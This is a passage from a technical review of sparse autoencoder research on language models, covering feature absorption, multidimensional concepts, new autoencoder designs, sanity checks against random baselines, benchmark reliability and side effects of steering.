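Suppose a model represents temperature by length along one direction, with cold at 1, mild at 2 and hot at 3. A ReLU latent that fires on mild but not cold must also fire on hot, so no single latent can fire only on mild. TopK fails in a different case because it always keeps the same number of latents, whether a concept needs one dimension or ten.

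*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025) summarises experiments with artificial clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU latents did poorly at picking out a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, and TopK reconstructed clusters badly when they had more dimensions than the SAE had active latents. This should be less of a problem for BatchTopK, which can use more latents for some inputs than for others.

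If a researcher finds no latent for a concept, the cause may therefore be the autoencoder's design rather than the model. Hindupur and colleagues propose an alternative, SpaDE, in which latents respond to an input's distance from learned reference points and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE recovered the difficult clusters, but the other tests used a small model trained on formal languages and an image model, so its value for large language models is still uncertain.

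Combining latents overcomes some of these limits. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examine when a set of ReLU latents can identify a concept by all firing together. In the temperature example, two latents are enough, one for "above cold" and one for "below hot". In general, a set can identify a concept this way only if no other inputs lie in the region enclosed by the concept's examples. If a model placed colours around a circle with grey at the centre, no set of latents could all fire together for every colour without also doing so for grey. The same problem can arise for nested concepts, when vectors for other pets lie among the vectors for dogs.

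Using a latent for each part of the circle and accepting an input when any of them fires would solve the colour problem. But this again represents one concept with many latents, and the researcher has to know which ones belong together.

### Why several dictionaries can be equally valid

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study curved arrangements of this kind, which they call manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B they found them for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. They distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent one:

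- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole curve, and the same group is active at every point.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and few are active together.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the curve.

On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, TopK autoencoders came closest to capturing the manifolds when about four latents could be active. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they became diluted. The choice of L0 therefore again affects more than the balance between sparsity and accuracy.

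Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. Some of the latents for years fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. A researcher who saw only a few examples of a last-digit latent might label it as a latent about particular years.

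This could explain why results differ between seeds. Different sets of latents can cover a circle equally well, like the two rotated dictionaries in the earlier plane, so two training runs could learn different latents without either being wrong. The circle itself would be reproducible, much like the subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

Bhalla and colleagues do not test whether the latents that change between seeds are the ones that cover manifolds. In GPT-2, the latents that changed mostly concerned spelling, and it is not obvious that these latents form a smooth curve.

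The curves could also come from correlated one-dimensional features, as Peng and colleagues argued in an earlier reply. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that the model uses the information, but separate directions for the two days could produce the same result, since the movement would weaken one and strengthen the other.

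To find latents that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which ones fire together more or less often than expected, given how often each fires and its links to the others. This separated latents for colours, days and temperatures much better than decoder similarity did, because latents for different parts of the same curve may have quite different decoder directions. They also found a curve for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. They regard the method as a workaround, since latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

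### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders in 2025 to reduce absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and the first few must reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss for a TopK version is

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

summed over the chosen sizes m. General concepts tend to go into the first latents, because these have to be useful on every kind of input.

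Chanin and colleagues say in *Feature Hedging* that the design trades absorption for hedging, and the single-latent example shows how. Suppose the smallest set contains only the pet latent. If the latent doesn't fire on dogs, as happens under absorption, its average error is 0.200, because the whole vector p + c is missing from 10% of texts. If it fires on all pets along p, the error falls to 0.100, so training no longer favours absorption. But the tilted direction has an even lower error, 0.070, so the latent hedges by learning that direction instead of p.

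They propose balancing hedging against absorption by giving each size its own weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the dog direction to the pet latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make them cancel. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner set gave almost perfect latents. They also show that one weight cannot always balance every feature.

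Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with five nested sizes, from 128 to 32,768 latents. When they gave each size 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, the autoencoder did better than both an ordinary one and a standard Matryoshka one at detecting concepts with few latents, avoiding feature splitting and changing one concept without affecting others. It also kept absorption low. On a related test, removing an unwanted association from a classifier, giving the smaller sizes more weight worked better, and they could not fully explain why.

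### Subspace-aware autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi's design, SASA, addresses multidimensional concepts by replacing single latents with groups. Each group is on or off as a whole, and when it is on, each of its latents can take any value. A group of two latents could therefore represent the whole circle of months. An additional penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within a group.

SASA was compared with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on GPT-2. Every design had 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active values per token. SASA's directions were divided into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token. The family absorption test extends the first-letter test to ten families of concepts, such as months, countries and animals. The member prediction test measures whether the latents that best detect a family also indicate which member is present.

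| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First-letter absorption, all main latents silent | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Family absorption, average | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA has much less absorption, but slightly worse reconstruction and less accurate descriptions. The first-letter test is the fairest comparison because it scores individual latents for every design. The family test compares a whole SASA group with single latents, which gives SASA an advantage. With groups of two instead of six, SASA's family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best alternative, but its average first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

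The comparison also weakens the case for Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK, not Matryoshka, had the lowest first-letter absorption of the three alternatives. This differs from the results on Gemma, possibly because of the model, dictionary size or sparsity, so nesting may not reduce absorption everywhere.

Groups also give some control over the output. In Mistral-7B, removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9% in prompts where one was expected. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These figures measure only the intended change, not side effects on other outputs.

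Larger units also create a new way for one label to cover several concepts. On artificial data, the penalty on unneeded dimensions reduced the effective dimension of groups for one-dimensional features only from 7.1 to 4.2, and the extra dimensions can hold other concepts. GPT-2 group 1473 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within it. A label for the whole group would have to be as broad as "time", so researchers would still have to look inside the group to find out which of the four is present.

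## Can a feature look interpretable without meaning much?

A label can predict well when a latent fires even if the model never learned the labelled concept or doesn't use it. Researchers usually write and test labels automatically, and often take a high score as a sign that the latent is meaningful. To check this assumption, several teams have run the same tests on models or autoencoders with random parts. On some tests, the random versions scored nearly the same as the real ones.

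### Automatic labels and their scores

Large dictionaries have too many latents to label by hand. EleutherAI, which publishes open-source labelling software, estimates that automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to label each latent from up to 15 of the passages on which it fires most strongly. They test the label on 100 other passages, 50 on which the latent fires at varying strengths and 50 random ones on which it doesn't fire. A second language model uses only the label to predict whether the latent fires on each test passage.

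The share of correct predictions is the detection score, so guessing gives 0.5.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the test passages are marked, and the second model judges whether the latent fires on them. In simulation, the second model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Simulation is older and costs much more.

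### How a poor label can get a good score

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, and a language model that has read the 15 strongest labels it "earthquakes".

| | Passages | About earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires strongly | 100 | 95 |
| Latent fires weakly | 900 | 225 |
| Latent does not fire | 99,000 | 680 |

The second model predicts that the latent fires whenever a passage is about earthquakes. If half the test passages come from the strong activations and half from passages where the latent doesn't fire, the model is right on 95% of the first half and 99.3% of the second, so the detection score is 0.97. But the latent also fires on 680 passages unrelated to earthquakes, nearly all of them weakly. If the first half is drawn instead from all 1,000 passages on which the latent fires, the model is right on only 32% of that half, and the score falls to 0.66.

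Sampling weak activations, as Korznikov and colleagues do, therefore exposes one kind of error but not missed cases. The latent fails to fire on 680 of the 1,000 passages about earthquakes, perhaps because narrower latents have absorbed them. These are only 0.7% of the passages on which it doesn't fire, so a random sample of 50 usually contains none. Without the missed passages, the score would be 0.660 instead of 0.657. Someone who used this latent to monitor for earthquakes would miss about two-thirds of the relevant passages and couldn't tell from the score.

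The overly broad label "stop" in Gao and colleagues' example scored well for the same reason. To find missed cases, a researcher has to search for passages that fit the label and check whether the latent fires on them.

### Autoencoders trained on random models

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so its latents should score low on a test of learned features. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version was the model before training. In another, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which left no consistent information about the words.

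In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions were nearly the same, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that labelling scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

A random network can produce latents with clear labels because it preserves structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix R. The result is

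Rx = f₁(Rw₁) + f₂(Rw₂) + …

Changing the directions leaves the strengths the same, so an autoencoder can still find a latent for each word. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

A latent that fires only on the word "man" is easy to label, but it shows little about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise.

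The experiment shows that a high average labelling score is not evidence that training created the features. It doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. Reproducibility seems to be a better test, since Gerasimov and colleagues found many stable latents in the trained GPT-2 and almost none in a random one.

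### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, and training only adjusts when they fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
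- With a frozen encoder, the directions along which the latents read the activations stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

Besides measuring interpretability, they used sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, they pick the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measure how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. For causal editing, they replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

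The best restricted versions scored close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The restricted scores don't all come from the same version. The table covers BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
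|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well on sparse probing but poorly on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

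The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Without turning, the best match among 73,728 random directions would be only about 0.1. But this turning explains only part of the result. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

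The frozen encoder is the most informative control for labels, because a label describes when a latent fires and both versions with a restricted decoder can still learn that. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so learning when to fire makes latents easier to label. Some random latents still got good labels, probably because a few among tens of thousands will match a nameable concept by chance.

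The experiments show that good scores on these tests don't prove an autoencoder has learned the right directions. Fully trained autoencoders may have learned them anyway, but the experiments can't settle this because nobody knows Gemma's true features.

Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data so that they could compare latents with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to recover them.

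When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which fits Peng and colleagues' principle that recovery is guaranteed only for sufficiently common features. The test may be harder than the real task in one respect, because the number of active features was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with only 7% for active latents in the Gemma autoencoders. It was easier in another, because the artificial features were independent. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

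### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Many comparisons between autoencoder designs use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the tests' random seed. He used the variation between runs to calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

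| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |

These thresholds account for noise in the test but not for differences between training runs. Across three seeds, the causal editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained autoencoder had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so scores of 0.73 and 0.72 are effectively tied.

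The last two tests in the table have more serious problems. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the latents for one concept, such as a profession, harms a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related ones. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men. It measures how much of the association disappears when the researcher removes the gender latents. When researchers removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

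Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and added a perfect one built from the true directions. With 10 latents removed, the spurious correlation removal test ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64). Scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with autoencoder quality at the test's standard setting. Chanin advises against using either test.

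This weakens some of the evidence in earlier sections. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary did slightly worse than a standard one on a test of whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected. If that test is as noisy as targeted probe perturbation, the difference is far too small to be meaningful. Nelson and colleagues' comparison, in which they removed an unwanted association from a classifier, is also doubtful.

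Sparse probing did better on the artificial data, where its scores rose with the similarity between the latents and the true features. The correlations were between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the autoencoders should have at least partly covered. This doesn't conflict with the results from partly random autoencoders, because a test can rank autoencoders roughly correctly and still give a poor one a high score. With 16 latents per concept, nearly all of Chanin's trained autoencoders detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

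Small differences between designs remain hard to measure. Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one setting, using three training seeds for each. The versions differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several other measures, including standard sparse probing with one latent, a different version scored best with each seed.

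Chanin couldn't check automatic labels in this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. So no one has yet tested whether features with higher labelling scores are more accurate.

### Comparing latents with human annotations

If people have already annotated the concepts in each input, researchers can compare latents with those annotations directly, without generating labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. One of their datasets consists of bird photographs with annotations such as "spotted breast".

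For each annotated concept, the method selects up to three latents that together fire on the right images. It starts with the latent that fits best, then adds latents that fit the images not yet covered. This allows for feature splitting, and it gave better matches than using one latent per concept. The match score is F1, which counts both false alarms and missed cases, so it would reveal the faults in the earthquake example.

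A latent could still match "spotted breast" only because it detects the kind of branch that spotted birds often sit on. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a plain breast to a spotted one. Their score adds the rise in how often latents for the new attribute fire to the fall in how often latents for the old one fire. If the "spotted" latents go from firing on 30% of the original pictures to 80% of the edited ones, and the "plain" latents go from 70% to 30%, the score is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

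Both measures separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. With random weights, the matching score fell clearly and the score on edited pictures fell to nearly zero. Three older measures were less reliable. One barely changed, one differed clearly on only one of the two image collections, and the third was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

The two new measures can disagree. As TopK dictionaries for the bird photographs grew, their latents matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. Larger dictionaries also produce more chance matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

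These results show that tests can detect whether an autoencoder has learned something. But a completely untrained autoencoder is an easier control to beat than the partly random ones that Korznikov and colleagues used. Klotz and colleagues also did not test an untrained image model. Their method works only for annotated concepts, and applying it to language models would require pairs of texts that differ in just one concept.

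### Structure in the data and variables in the model

Even a latent that passes all these tests may describe the data rather than the model's computation. Suppose a model draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever animal those numbers describe.

An autoencoder trained on the second half would probably find latents for animals such as "giraffe" and "elephant", because one active latent per animal is much sparser than fifty active attributes. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". The labels would be accurate, and the latents would fire on the right requests, but the second half has no separate variable for giraffes. Suitable values of the fifty numbers would make it draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none. A researcher who knew only the animal latents would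 not expect it to be able to do so.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the general argument. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Training an autoencoder only on one layer's activations provides no information about which of those patterns later layers use. The earlier example of coloured shapes has the same problem.

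Some patterns may be by-products of a computation. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only the direction that gives the answer. The neurons' activations also vary along other directions, and an autoencoder may assign latents to those.

One reply is that language models, unlike the animal model, do a huge number of different things, and only a few of them on any one input. An autoencoder with a limited dictionary doesn't have room for a thousand animal latents if it also has to cover Latin grammar and computer code. It may therefore do better with fifty attribute latents that fire together whenever the text is about animals. Training also favors using patterns in the data that help with prediction, so many of the patterns in a model's activations may be ones it uses.

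A model could also use both the animal and the attribute descriptions. Some later computations might look up facts about elephants, while others use furriness to predict whether someone with allergies will sneeze. If each animal's direction is a sum of attribute directions, either the animals or the attributes can account for the whole activation, but adding both counts everything twice. No single dictionary would then give all the variables the model uses at their correct strengths, which is another problem for the idea of one true list of features.

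Nobody has shown how many real latents are misleading in this way. Apollo Research's examples are hypothetical, and a description that differs from the model's own can still be useful. But the results from random networks show that data alone can produce latents with clear labels. Apollo Research suggests also using information about the computation, such as by training on several layers at once or decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations. Changing a latent and watching the output is only a partial check, because adding the "giraffe" direction would make the animal model draw a giraffe just by setting the right attributes.

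### Known and unknown concepts

If latents captured a model's concepts well, they should make good detectors of those concepts. Chanin summarises two negative results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when training examples were scarce, some were mislabelled, or the test data differed from the training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety-related detection task, and announced in the title of its report that it was giving autoencoder research a lower priority.

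A likely reason is that logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder's directions are fixed before anyone specifies the concept. In the first-letter experiments, too, a probe trained to detect letters did so better than any latent.

In 2025, Peng and colleagues replied that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. Suppose a company wants to know why some customer chats end in complaints. It could look for latents that fire more often in those chats, read their labels, and check the most promising ideas on new chats. The company could get the right idea even from a latent that misses two-thirds of the relevant cases, though that latent would be a bad monitor.

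The negative results concern concepts that researchers had already chosen, so they neither contradict nor support this reply. A direct test would generate ideas using a trained autoencoder, a partly random one and a simple comparison of word frequencies, then count how many from each hold up when checked.

How much a feature proves depends on whether the claim is about the data or the model. A pattern found in customer chats is real if it holds up in new chats, whether or not the model uses it. But someone who finds a latent for deception and concludes that the model is planning to deceive also needs evidence that the model's computation uses that latent, and that the latent does more than detect text about deception.

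## Why does steering one feature change other behaviour?

Steering a latent can change other behaviour because a push along its direction also affects other concepts. Anthropic researchers ran into this problem in 2024 when they tried to reduce social biases by steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that the passages that activate a latent may not predict the effects of steering it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) mentions a similar case from 2024, in which steering made a model safer but worse at unrelated tasks.

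### What steering does to the activations

To steer with a latent, a researcher encodes the activation vector x, replaces the latent's activation zᵢ with a chosen value v, and decodes the result. The decoded vector lacks whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so a careful experiment adds back the reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂:

x′ = Dz′ + c + ε

Here z′ is z with zᵢ replaced by v. Since x = Dz + c + ε, everything except the steered latent cancels:

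x′ = x + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

Leaving out the reconstruction error ε can distort the experiment considerably. If the autoencoder explains 80% of the variance, ε is typically about 45% as long as the activation's deviation from its mean (√0.2 ≈ 0.45). A researcher could easily mistake the effects of omitting it for effects of the latent.

Setting a latent to a fixed value v also changes it by a different amount in each context. If v is 50, the latent rises by 50 where it was off and by 10 where it was at 40, but falls by 10 where it was at 60. Duan avoids this by adding the same amount of dᵢ everywhere.

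### How the push reaches other concepts

The simplest cause is overlap between feature directions. If two unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding 50 units along one increases the projection onto the other by 5. If the second feature usually has a strength of 5 to 10 when present, the model may behave as if that feature were weakly present.

Superposition makes some overlap between feature directions unavoidable. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Steering by 50 units along one direction therefore shifts the projection onto another direction by about 1, typically. One shift of that size is probably harmless, but steering causes thousands of them at once.

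What matters for behaviour is how later parts of the model read the activations. If uⱼ is some later activation and gⱼ is the direction in which a change to x raises uⱼ fastest, then for a small push of size α

change in uⱼ ≈ α gⱼ·dᵢ

Duan uses this approximation to explain why side effects should be larger when dᵢ overlaps with many such directions.

The approximation fails for larger pushes because later layers are not linear. Suppose the push raises the input of a ReLU neuron by 5. If the input was −20, the neuron's output stays at 0. If it was −3, the output rises from 0 to 2, and if it was 4, the output rises by 5. The same push can therefore have different effects in different sentences.

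Steering one feature very strongly can weaken other features, even if their directions don't overlap with it. Many models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. If the vector has length 100 and a researcher adds 300 units at right angles to it, the new length is about 316. After rescaling, the original features have about 32% of their former strength. The steered vector may also be unlike any activation the model produced in training, so there is little reason to expect normal behaviour.

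Some side effects come from links between concepts in the model itself. A model that treats a story as set in France can reasonably predict that the characters speak French and pay in euros, so steering even a perfectly clean latent for France would also change the language and the currency. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing such a latent could make other countries more likely, shift associations with languages or alter the grammar. Whether these changes count as side effects depends on the purpose, since a novelist would probably want the currency to match the setting, but someone correcting a single fact would not want other details to change.

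Finally, the latent's direction may contain parts of other concepts. Steering with the French poetry latent from the earlier example would also suppress Harry Potter at any strength.

### Steering four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering a latent that detects one concept changes only that concept. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and labelled each for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

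Researchers trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations that sentences varying in topic and sentiment produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For some of the autoencoders, they made a disproportionate share of the science sentences positive, to see whether correlated concepts would become entangled.

They began by measuring how well the latents detect the concepts. A classifier predicts each concept from all the latents, which shows how important each latent is for each concept. Disentanglement is a property of one latent. If pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's importance that belongs to concept j, then

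Dᵢ = 1 + Σ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the concepts and the logarithm has base 4, the number of concepts. A latent that matters only for tense scores 1. One that matters equally for tense and voice scores 0.5, and one that matters equally for all four concepts scores 0.

Completeness is measured for one concept at a time. The formula is the same, but the shares are each latent's contribution to predicting that concept, and the base of the logarithm is the number of latents. The score is 1 if only one latent contributes and falls as the prediction is spread over more latents. In a dictionary of 100 latents, a concept spread evenly over ten of them would score 0.5.

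The autoencoders had high disentanglement, meaning that most latents were informative about only one concept, but relatively low completeness, because each concept was spread over many latents. For most designs, a classifier gained little from using more than about ten latents. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering with one latent might have too little effect on its own concept but would not affect others.

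To test this, they found the latent that correlated best with each concept value, such as past tense, and set it to five times its highest activation on the training sentences. They added back the reconstruction error, so it could not account for the results. A classifier on the model's last layer then measured how much the score (logit) of every concept value changed. They define the latent's selectivity as

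S = |change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

Suppose steering towards positive sentiment raises "positive" by 2 and changes each of the eight values of voice, tense and domain by 1. Then the selectivity, S, is 2/8, or 0.25. The table gives the average selectivity for three designs. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between pairs of activations instead of single activations.

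| Autoencoder | Correlation of science and positive | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Steering usually moved the target in the right direction, but it also changed much else. ReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.25, so the intended effect was about a quarter of the sum of the unintended ones. Because that sum has seven to nine terms, a typical unintended effect was roughly half as large as the intended one. The most selective latent in this group scored only 0.36.

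Correlated training data don't seem to be the main cause. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity for TopK autoencoders on Pythia but raised it for TopK autoencoders on Gemma. Correlation may still matter in individual cases. After steering towards science, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had a rare genetic disorder. With an autoencoder trained on sentences in which science and positive sentiment were completely correlated, the girl was also "brave", but this is only one pair of samples.

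The 0.25 may exaggerate the problem for typical autoencoders, because those ReLU autoencoders were barely sparse, with about half their latents active at once. The TopK autoencoders on Gemma were much sparser and more selective, but explained only 78% of the variance. The steering was also very strong, so some of the leakage may come from pushing activations outside their normal range.

All the sentences came from one grammar and varied in only four labelled concepts. Ordinary text varies in far more ways. Each concept added to the test adds to the sum of unintended effects, so selectivity scores cannot be compared between tests with different numbers of concepts, and 0.25 is not an estimate of how selective latents are in general. The experiment does show that high disentanglement scores are not enough to predict selective steering.

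### Why additive effects can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues tested whether low selectivity could arise because latents interfere with one another, so that steering one changes what another does. They steered two latents separately, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum matched the combined effect almost perfectly at every strength they tried, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

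Two latents can have additive effects even if each affects more than one concept. Additivity means only that each latent's effect is the same with or without the other. Suppose that latent A raises "positive" by 2 and "past tense" by 1, and latent B raises "positive" by 0.5 and "past tense" by 3. If the effects are additive, steering with both raises "positive" by 2.5 and "past tense" by 4.

Evidence that two features don't interact therefore doesn't show that each controls only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues draw the same conclusion about circuits, where researchers sometimes infer that two sets of components have independent functions because the sets don't overlap.

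Additivity could still be useful because it makes combined effects predictable. In the example, adding latent A at full strength and subtracting a third of latent B would leave tense unchanged and still raise "positive" by about 1.8, if B's effects scale with its strength and reverse when it is subtracted. Mueller and colleagues tested only increases. This correction would also work only for side effects that someone had already measured.

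### Latents that detect and latents that control

Steering can work poorly partly because researchers usually choose a latent by the text that activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that detect a concept in the input from latents that control it in the output.

Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's output, a technique known as the logit lens. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that are also on this list. The output score is roughly the probability of the most likely token on the list when the latent is amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

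Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored highly on both.

Two latents show the difference between input and output scores. One at layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering with it did little at moderate strengths, and at a high strength it made Gemma repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, though too much strength led to "hair hair hair".

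Latents with high scores on both measures can also have side effects. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model write "lenses". Arad and colleagues found that such latents tend to promote words that often occur next to the expected word, rather than the word itself.

Choosing latents by their effect can strengthen steering without making it more selective. Mueller and colleagues used a similar approach, choosing the latents with the largest estimated effect on the target's score. The intended effects became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly. A latent with a strong effect on one concept can also strongly affect others, and neither the output score nor this estimate penalizes these side effects.

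### Comparison with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests steering with latents against simpler ways of making a model write about a concept. A language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, is fluent and follows the user's instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

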